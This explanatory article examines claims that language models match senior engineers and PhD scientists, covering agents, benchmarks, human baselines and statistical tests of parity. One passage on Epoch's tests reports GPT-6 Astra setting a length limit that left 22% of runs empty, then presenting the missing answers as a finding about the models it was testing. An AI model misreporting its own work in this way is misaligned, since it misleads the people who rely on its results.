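# How useful language models are in software engineering and research, and how to test claims that they match skilled professionals

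## What is being claimed about language models and skilled work

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Since 2025, the companies that build these models, along with some researchers and journalists, have claimed that the models do skilled work as well as experienced professionals, usually senior software engineers or scientists with doctorates. A parity claim is a claim that a model does some kind of work as well as a stated group of people. Employers may rely on such claims when they decide whom to hire, and engineers may rely on them when they decide what work to give a model.

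### Agents, tests and trials

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop with tools. If an engineer asks it to fix a faulty program, for example, the model returns a command, perhaps to open a file. The software runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which returns the next command. The loop continues until the work is finished or a limit stops it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of jobs on a computing cluster. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. The agent tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

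The software around a model is called its scaffold, though some companies call it a "harness". It supplies the tools, standing instructions and memory. The model needs memory because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session exceeded that limit, older scaffolds replaced the record with a summary, which could leave out why an earlier repair had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, describes a change to Codex, the company's coding scaffold, that lets the model keep notes and search the earlier record. The same model can therefore do better in one scaffold than in another, so a test score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

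Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, gives the model a real codebase and bug report, and counts the task as solved if the model's change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. When work can't be checked automatically, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading it. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced a benchmark with 60 research problems written by working scientists, each with a ten-point rubric and a pass mark of seven. A second model grades the answers. OpenAI held back other questions to watch for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

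Software teams have their own test of code, which predates AI. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits the change as a pull request. Others review it, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the project. Reviewers check whether the code works and whether other engineers will be able to understand it and build on it. The amount of a model's code that gets merged is therefore a better measure of its work than the total amount it produces.

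None of this shows whether AI makes people faster. Comparing programmers who use it with programmers who don't can mislead, because those who chose to use it may already have been quicker. A randomized trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people or tasks to use AI or not. The two groups then differ only in their use of AI and by chance, and the chance differences tend to shrink as the trial gets larger. A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Researchers calculate it with a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If a trial finds a 20% gain in speed, with an interval from a 5% loss to a 45% gain, the result is compatible with no effect. An interval from a 15% to a 25% gain would be much stronger evidence that AI helps. Neither interval shows whether the tasks were typical or the model was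 up to date.

### The leading models in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Anthropic's newest, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are two versions of one underlying model, and Fable is the one with safeguards for general use. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's current family is Gemini 4. Which model ranks highest depends on the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had reported a similar split for its predecessor, using indices from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering,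 against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. The differences can be slight for everyday purposes, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, advises keeping Fable 5.2 for hard, complex or long tasks and sees little advantage over Claude Opus 5.5 elsewhere. Engineers use these models to write and review code, find faults and move software between systems. Researchers use them to debug training runs, carry out experiments and interpret the results. People also hand over larger pieces of work than before. In a seven-month study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while more sessions covered whole jobs such as deploying software or analysing data.

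### The best-known claims

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. At the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to Pique Newsmagazine. OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's model, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

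Altman was describing what a conversation feels like. People earn a doctorate through years of original research in one narrow field, and nobody has one in everything, so the phrase identifies a group of people but no work on which to compare the model with them. The phrase was also commercially useful, because OpenAI was trying to raise huge sums for chips and data centres. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing" from an industry that needed to keep up the hype. OpenAI's own researchers were more guarded that December, reporting that the newer GPT-5.2 passed only 25% of the research problems in their benchmark and that scientists still relied on human judgment to frame problems and check results.

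The other famous claim concerns the share of code that AI writes. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that in three to six months we would live in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for and make the main design decisions. Retellings often omit this qualification. Later that year he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". About seven months after the prediction, the AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Using public statements and private conversations, it estimated that AI wrote more like 50% of merged lines across the company.

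The numbers have risen since, and Anthropic now defines them more carefully. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), but he is only one engineer and he builds the tool. In its June essay Anthropic said that it could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into production across the company in May 2026. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Figures of 50, 80, 90 and 100% can therefore all be accurate, because they cover different dates, people and definitions of code. Anthropic has a financial interest in these figures because it sells the tool, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

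In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Pichai was speaking at Cloud Next, Google's conference for cloud customers, where he also announced a $240 billion backlog of orders, according to The Next Web's *Pichai opens Cloud Next 2026 with $240B backlog, 750M Gemini users*. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* described staff joking that the AI was bad at coding and made their jobs harder. AI companies are also not typical. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, asked developers at more than 500 organisations in early 2026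 how much of their merged code was AI-generated, and their own estimates averaged about 30% (*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*).

More recent claims tend to use job titles instead of degrees. TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer* took its headline from praise for Fable 5.2 in November 2026; "staff" is a grade above senior. Such comparisons can be less impressive once the details are known. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a short prompt. (Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text.) An OpenAI researcher said at the presentation that a team of senior researchers might once have done this. According to an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a colleague, Jason Liu, then explained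 that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training. The agent had adapted it and run the job, which would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Liu still thought it "a huge deal", and it may well be. His version is more useful to outsiders than the original comparison because it specifies the task, the people and the time.

### Four quantities in one claim

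"As good as a senior engineer" can refer to any of four quantities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Autonomous performance is what an agent achieves with no human help after the request. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) measured it by giving six models tasks from their own organisation and grading the outputs by the standard for staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's items on average. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models did not meet the standard either. Models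 do much better where the goal is fixed and easy to measure. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Uplift is the increase in people's output or speed from using AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers have overestimated such gains in earlier research. The poll had no comparison group, which a randomized trial of developers would include.

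Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives another reason for caution. If a fraction *p* of someone's time goes on a task, and AI makes that task *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. An engineer who spends half the week writing code would finish the week's work about 1.8 times as fast if AI made the coding ten times as fast, and only twice as fast if the coding took no time at all.

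An organisation's total output is what it delivers, such as working features or research findings, but activity is easier to count. Mink, in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*, reported that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research operation, which measures running time, not results. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and adds that human review has become a bottleneck.

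Replacement means that an employer no longer needs a person for the work. It can happen to a single task long before it happens to a whole job. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Whole jobs are harder to replace. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

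The share of code that AI writes is different from all four of these. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so the share can rise much faster than useful output. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really had written 90% of the code at Anthropic, it would have made the engineers there less than twice as productive.

An invented example shows the difference. Ines is one of four engineers at a payments company, each of whom works forty hours a week. Before they had an agent, she spent twenty hours a week writing ten small code changes, eight reviewing colleagues' changes, and twelve on planning, meetings and customers' problems. Now the agent writes all ten changes. Six are fit to merge and four have faults, so its autonomous performance is 60%. Ines spends five hours checking the changes, half an hour each, and another five repairing the faulty ones. Work that took her twenty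 hours now takes ten, an uplift of two on this part of her job. Her whole week's work now takes thirty hours instead of forty, an uplift of 1.33.

Ines and her colleagues each spend their ten spare hours on ten more changes. But a careful review takes forty minutes, and each engineer has eight hours a week for reviewing, which is enough for only twelve changes. The company's output therefore rises from ten changes per engineer to twelve, or 20%, and the rest wait in a queue. The company still employs all four engineers, so replacement is zero. If the agent wrote nine-tenths of the merged lines, the company could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code. A rival with the same agent and the same uplift might keep its output at forty changes a week. It would then need 120 hours of work instead of 160, and could manage with three engineers if they could take on the fourth one's meetings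 and customers.

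## Turning a claim of expert ability into one that can be tested

The example of the payments company's agent gave a figure for the agent because it specified the work, the people doing it and the criteria for merging a change. Most public claims specify none of these. Testing one requires rewriting it as a statement with six blanks, then filling them in.

1. Which professionals? A "scientist" may be a first-year doctoral student or a professor, working inside or outside their own specialty.
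2. Which tasks? Answering a question that someone else has posed is different from deciding which question to study.
3. What context and tools does each side have? An engineer who has spent three years on a codebase knows things that no file records. A model may or may not have web search.
4. How much time and money does each side get? A model with a hundred attempts has an advantage over a person with one.
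5. What counts as success? It could be an answer that matches a key, a piece of work that a reviewer accepts, or a result that holds up in use.
6. How reliably must each side succeed? An average hides whether the failures are predictable.

"As good as a senior engineer" might then become: "Given a bug report from this company's own queue, the codebase, its tests and $20 of computing, the agent produces a fix that the maintainer merges unchanged at least as often as engineers with five years' experience and half a day each do. When it fixes a bug once, it fixes it again in at least nine of ten repeat runs." This version is specific enough that a test could show it to be false. If the person making a claim can't fill in one of the blanks, their evidence probably doesn't cover that part of the claim.

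### "PhD-level in science"

The obvious test of this phrase is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, while people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field got 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes found later. The people from other fields could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on the average question. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert baseline as 70%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

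Guessing raises low scores more than high ones. If someone knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 39% therefore corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers, 70% to knowing 60%, and 92% to knowing 89%. These figures are rough because test-takers can often rule out an option or two, but GPT-4 was further behind the experts than its raw score suggests.

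The GPQA comparison fills in the six blanks like this:

| Blank | What the comparison supplies |
|---|---|
| Professionals | People with a doctorate, or working towards one, in the question's field |
| Tasks | Multiple-choice questions in three sciences, each with a known answer |
| Context and tools | The question and its four options, with nothing to find out by experiment |
| Time and money | The highest reasoning setting for GPT-5.2; no matching budget for the experts |
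| Success | Picking the right option, whatever the reasoning behind it |
| Reliability | An average over all the questions |

The claim is true on these terms, since models now do better on difficult science questions than specialists do in their own fields, and a single model does so in all three sciences. That breadth is unusual, as people highly skilled in another field scored only 34%, a little better than chance. But the models' scores don't establish that a model can choose a worthwhile problem, design an experiment or notice that its data are wrong, because none of the questions require it to.

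The size of the lead is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the March 2026 launch page for a later model, lists GPT-5.2's 92.4% as a score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Its compilers kept a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This selection inflates those experts' own results on Diamond, while the 65% and 74% come from the full set, which includes questions that the experts got wrong. The newest scores are also too close to rank models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of about five questions. The same month Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because models now score too near the top for it to separate them.

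The sixth blank matters most when one task depends on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models succeeded 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed four times out of four across closely related prompts. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 97%, that gives 89% for four tasks, which accounts for most of the drop, and 54% for twenty.

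### Exam problems and research problems

The OpenAI benchmark of research problems mentioned earlier is half of a test called FrontierScience. The other half has problems in the style of the international science olympiads, which are contests for the best school students. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad half and 25% on the research half.

For the olympiad half, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 former medallists and national coaches to write original problems, each with one short answer. A typical physics problem describes two masses in a rotating system, and the solver must give a single formula for a point where a third mass would be in equilibrium. GPT-5 grades the answer by checking only whether the model's formula is equivalent to the correct one.

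For the research half, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote subproblems of the kind that come up during a research project. Each should take a researcher at least three to five hours. In one, the solver must derive how certain waves travel through a plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along and across a magnetic field. The rubric gives one point for keeping only the first two harmonics and one and a half for the condition under which the waves become unstable. GPT-5 adds up the points. The pass mark of seven has a large effect on the headline figure, since a model that earned six points on every problem would score 0%.

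The two halves have different pass marks, so the scores don't show that GPT-5.2 was a third as good at research as at exams. The writers also tested their draft problems on OpenAI's own models and discarded or changed those that the models handled well. Low scores are partly a result of this filtering, which Wang and colleagues expect to count against OpenAI's models more than others. Nor do the scores show that GPT-5.2 fell well short of a scientist with a doctorate, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure how scientists do on the test. A polymer chemist would probably fail the plasma problem, and so might a plasma physicist who works on something else. The first blank is therefore empty, and 25% could be above or below the score of a typical researcher.

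The score also doesn't show how reliable the model is. Wang and colleagues averaged 30 trials of the research half, so 25% could mean that GPT-5.2 passed the same 15 of the 60 problems every time, or that it passed each of the 60 in a quarter of the trials. In the first case, a researcher who knew which 15 it passed could hand over work with some confidence, but in the second they would have to check everything. The score also depends on how much computation the model uses for reasoning. Giving GPT-5.2 more raised its research score from 18% to 25% and its olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1%.

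FrontierScience is more useful for tracking change. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, the older GPT-4o scored 12% on the olympiad half and less than 1% on the research half. In March 2026 OpenAI reported research scores of 33.0% for GPT-5.4 and 36.7% for its more expensive Pro version. The highest research score on LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* leaderboard is 38.3%, for Meta's Muse Spark. Olympiad scores have moved less. The best score on Wizwand's *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad* in May 2026 was 80%, from a system that runs several agents in parallel.

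These figures are probably out of date. OpenAI did not include FrontierScience in the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September, but the model scored 64.6% on a different test, Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither 25% nor even 38% is therefore a reliable limit on what models can do in research now.

### Whether a test measures the ability it is named for

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability or by rewarding something else. As a test of doctoral-level science, GPQA leaves out most of what researchers do and rewards solvers who can eliminate three wrong options but can't derive the right one. The research half of FrontierScience removes the options and gives credit for intermediate steps. It still supplies the problem, though, and Wang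 and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover proposing new ideas or working in a laboratory. A richer test like this is also harder to grade objectively, and its scores depend on how well GPT-5 applies the rubrics.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in more than a hundred subjects. Two-fifths of the questions are mathematics. Others are very specialised, such as how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. The exam includes only questions that leading models had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low, and GPT-4o got 2.7%. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both with tools. Tools raised GPT-5.4's score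 from 39.8% to 52.1%. According to the paper, a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

An exam that works well for people can also be a poor measure of a model's readiness for a job. A university can choose doctoral students partly by their results in organic chemistry because people who do well in the exam tend to have abilities it doesn't test, such as persistence or noticing that an instrument has drifted. A model trained on a vast amount of text may do well in the exam without having those abilities. Epoch AI's work tasks provide some evidence of this, since the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of capabilities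 were among those that fell short in Hong's test.

### The argument that human-level intelligence is already here

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego argue for a much broader conclusion from models' performance, that current language models have general intelligence. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a definition of general intelligence as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

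Chen and colleagues judge models by the standard we apply to people. We don't expect people to know everything or never make a mistake before we call them intelligent, and we judge them by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. In the university's account of the essay, Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they use. The first is ordinary conversation, and GPT-4.5 had already passed for human 73% of the time in one version of the Turing test. The second includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that models have reached the first two levels, which is more than we ask of most people.

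They also answer several objections to calling models intelligent. They argue that a model doesn't need a body to be intelligent, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They compare the facts that models invent to people's false memories. And although models rarely act unless someone gives them a task, they argue that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. These arguments are persuasive against critics who demand from a model what no individual could do.

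However, it doesn't show that models match professionals at their work. The comparison is with people in general, and most of them are generally intelligent but couldn't do a biochemist's job. The tasks are whatever people can do with their minds, and the definition doesn't set a budget or a success rate. Someone could accept the whole argument and still not know whether to give a model a particular piece of research.

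Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the conclusion in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that general intelligence has traditionally meant coping with unfamiliar situations, and that companies now train models on material close to the tests. In one experiment they cite, people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but they judged in different ways. The difference showed only when the evidence was thin or conflicting, when people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

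Later results have weakened part of their reply. They played down AI's mathematical results, saying that it had mostly just quickly recombined known techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous bound of 240. By late November, Kelly and colleagues could also cite computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

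The philosopher Tim Maudlin made an objection that doesn't depend on models' current limitations. Commenting on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, he pointed out that an enormous table of stored replies could in principle hold a conversation without being intelligent. We infer that someone is intelligent because that best explains their behaviour, and part of our evidence is that they are human. Maudlin compares this to recognising an apple, where a glance is normally enough, but not if many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and says that a model's known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain its behaviour. That seems too strong, because knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't tell us which problems it can solve, and Bergen, one of the essay's authors, points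 out that nobody has a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

Chen and colleagues can reply to Maudlin that they rely on a wide range of evidence rather than a glance, and that a stored table on that scale is impossible in practice. This reply has some force on the question of intelligence. But whether or not models are intelligent, Maudlin is right that we can conclude more from a person's exam result than from the same result by a model, because of what we know about people. An employer can avoid this problem by testing the model on a sample of the actual job, alongside people who do that job well.

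## Choosing the people to compare the model with

Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Researchers have to decide whom to recruit, how many, what to pay them, how long to give them and what help to allow. Any of these decisions can change whether the model appears to match people, even if the model's score stays the same.

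### Expertise, familiarity, time and pay

A model that scored 50% on the GPQA science questions would have beaten the skilled people from other fields and lost to the specialists. Some tasks need two kinds of expertise. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, researchers recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They also required at least two years of Python experience and checked applicants' CVs. Without the programming requirement, a good biologist could have failed because of weak programming, which would have made the models look better by comparison.

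Familiarity with a project is harder to equalise. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with building engineers on eight projects, such as forecasting how many people will occupy a building the next day. The baseline for each project was the engineer who had already done it at work and contributed it to the benchmark. The engineers averaged 84 points out of 100 and the agents 78. The engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each project, while the agents took nine minutes on average.

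The agents got this close only after a lot of explanation. Each engineer first wrote a request as if to a colleague. An AI reviewer then questioned the engineer about everything the request left out, which took a median of 65 minutes, and rewrote the request. On the seven projects with both versions, agents succeeded 5% of the time with the original request and 76% with the new one. Many failures involved details only the engineer knew, such as which columns a data file should contain. A second engineer from outside the project might have failed for the same reason, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one. Their result is therefore more relevant to a manager who can write a full specification than to one who wants to pass on a two-line request.

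The engineers' success rate of 100%, against 79% for the agents, means very little. Jiang and colleagues accepted a project only if the engineer's own result met every passing threshold, which guaranteed that every engineer in the comparison passed, including one who scored 27.

Time and pay affect how hard people try. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they finished, so they made $40 an hour if they used all the time and $200 an hour if they submitted after one hour. Unless organisers also reward quality, a flat fee encourages experts to hurry, which makes the model look better by comparison.

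### What researchers should report

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives three principles for a fair comparison. The design should allow for differences between people and machines, such as people getting tired and forgetting things. People and machines should get the same test items, or items of matched difficulty. Researchers should also follow normal practice in psychology, which includes trying the test on a few people first, reporting how much participants varied, and not using members of the research team as participants. Cowley and colleagues found well-known claims that fell far short of these principles. In one case, researchers announced that an image classifier surpassed human performance after comparing it with a single person.

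*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological skills, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any field. A report should give:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their version of the test and the model's;
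- the time they had, the time they actually spent, and the tools they could use;
- how the researchers motivated them, and any signs that they weren't trying.

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could meet every requirement with a baseline of three unmotivated students, though readers would be able to see that from the report.

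### The average expert and the best expert

Even a well-run baseline can produce several different "expert scores". Suppose experts' scores on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If researchers recruit two experts at random and keep the higher score, its expected value is 50 + 10/√π, or about 55.6. With three experts, the expected highest score is 50 + 15/√π, or about 58.5, and with ten it is about 65.

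A model that scores 54 beats the average expert, and about 66% of all experts. But its chance of beating both members of a random pair is only 0.66<sup>2</sup>, or 43%. Its chance of beating all three experts in a random group of three is 28%, and for a group of ten it is between 1 and 2%. A company could therefore accurately report that the model beats the average expert, while a critic could accurately report that it usually loses to the best of three.

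This ambiguity affected a mathematics competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* had advertised the event for March 30, 2025, with prizes. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty outstanding undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams, with internet access and four and a half hours for 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time but long since overtaken, scored higher than the average team but lower than the teams combined.

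The right people to compare a model with depend on the decision the comparison will inform. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do what its staff do should compare it with typical staff. For deciding whether a model can go beyond what people have managed, the best person is a better standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best attempt by at least two experts on each task. This standard rises with the number of people who try, so a report that uses it should include that number. The most informative figure is often the share of experts that the model beats, although estimating it takes more than two or three people.

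### Whether the people may use AI

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated client, explores the client's data and builds an agent, which then has to handle new cases. For a human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The model they were compared with was also Opus 4.8, working alone in a scaffold that the researchers had written.

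| What the client wanted | Lower human score | Higher human score | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Turning customer calls into records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations in documents | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
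| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Opus 4.8 beat the average of the two people on three tasks, but beat the better of them only on slides. More importantly, each human score may combine the person's work with Opus 4.8's. The comparison can test whether a person adds anything to Opus 4.8, but not how well these people would have done by themselves, because there was no group without AI.

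The human participants probably did add something, mainly by asking questions. They drew out 83% of the client's requirements on average, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. They typically went back to the client more than twenty times while they built, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions at the start. But the researchers' scaffold may explain part of the gap. It had one part of the agent pass written instructions to another, and in 4 of 18 Opus 4.8 builds for tasks with attached files, the instructions left out the name of the field that contained the files. This never happened when the model worked alone in Claude Code, the tool that the people could use.

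Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should put much more effort into testing people and AI as teams. They think contests between a lone model and a lone person push developers towards replacing workers, and neglect skills such as asking questions and admitting uncertainty. They also cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate could make the team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues accept that team tests are slow and expensive, and would keep tests of models alone for quick screening and use real participants mainly for systems close to release.

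The argument for letting participants use AI is strongest for decisions about work. Many engineers now use AI every day, and testing them without it is a little like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. If an employer is considering giving a job entirely to an agent, the relevant alternative is an engineer with their usual tools. A ban on AI is also difficult to enforce. *ABC-Bench* checked for AI use by using screenshots of participants' screens and comparing their answers with those of models.

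Still, a baseline of people using AI changes whenever a better model comes out, so it is a poor way to track progress over several years. It can also hide how much of the work the person did. A study with enough money would test people alone, people with AI and AI alone. Comparing people alone with AI alone would show how their abilities differ, and comparing people with AI to AI alone would show whether the person is still worth including. Researchers who can afford only one human group should at least say what help it had if they call its score "human performance".

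### Testing for equality

Finding no statistically significant difference between the experts and the model doesn't establish that they are equally good. A study with three experts and noisy scores will rarely find a significant difference, even when the true difference is large.

A non-inferiority test deals with this by making the researchers prove that any shortfall is small. Before seeing the data, they choose a margin, the largest shortfall that they would still count as practically equal. They then calculate the difference *D*, the model's average minus the experts' average, and a lower confidence bound for it:

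lower bound = *D* − *t* × √(*s*<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n*<sub>m</sub> + *s*<sub>h</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n*<sub>h</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>h</sub> are the standard deviations of the model's and the people's scores, *n*<sub>m</sub> and *n*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of runs and people, and *t* is a multiplier of about 1.8 for samples of around ten. If the margin is one point and the bound is above −1, the data rule out a shortfall of more than one point, and the model is "non-inferior". If the bound is below −1, the researchers have not shown that the model is non-inferior, though it may still be as good as the people.

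*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) used this test to compare agents with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, as security analysts do with malware. The study used two small programs: RPC, which has its own communication protocol, and Secrets, an encrypted file manager. A rubric gave up to seven points for understanding each one. The human scores came from an earlier study with 48 participants. For each program, Doria and colleagues selected the ten participants who had earned the most points per unit of time. They set the margin at one point because even strong analysts sometimes miss one item on the rubric.

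The main comparison was with a group of three "frontier" models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model analysed each program five times. On RPC the models averaged 5.20 and the top ten people 6.70. The difference was −1.50 and the lower bound was −2.21, so the group did not pass. The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper bound of about −0.79. The models as a group were therefore clearly worse than the top ten, but the data don't show whether they were more than a point worse.

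On Secrets, the models averaged 5.07 and the people 5.50, a difference of −0.43 with a lower bound of −0.92. The group passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 0.9. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before they see the bound, or they could choose one that gives the conclusion they want.

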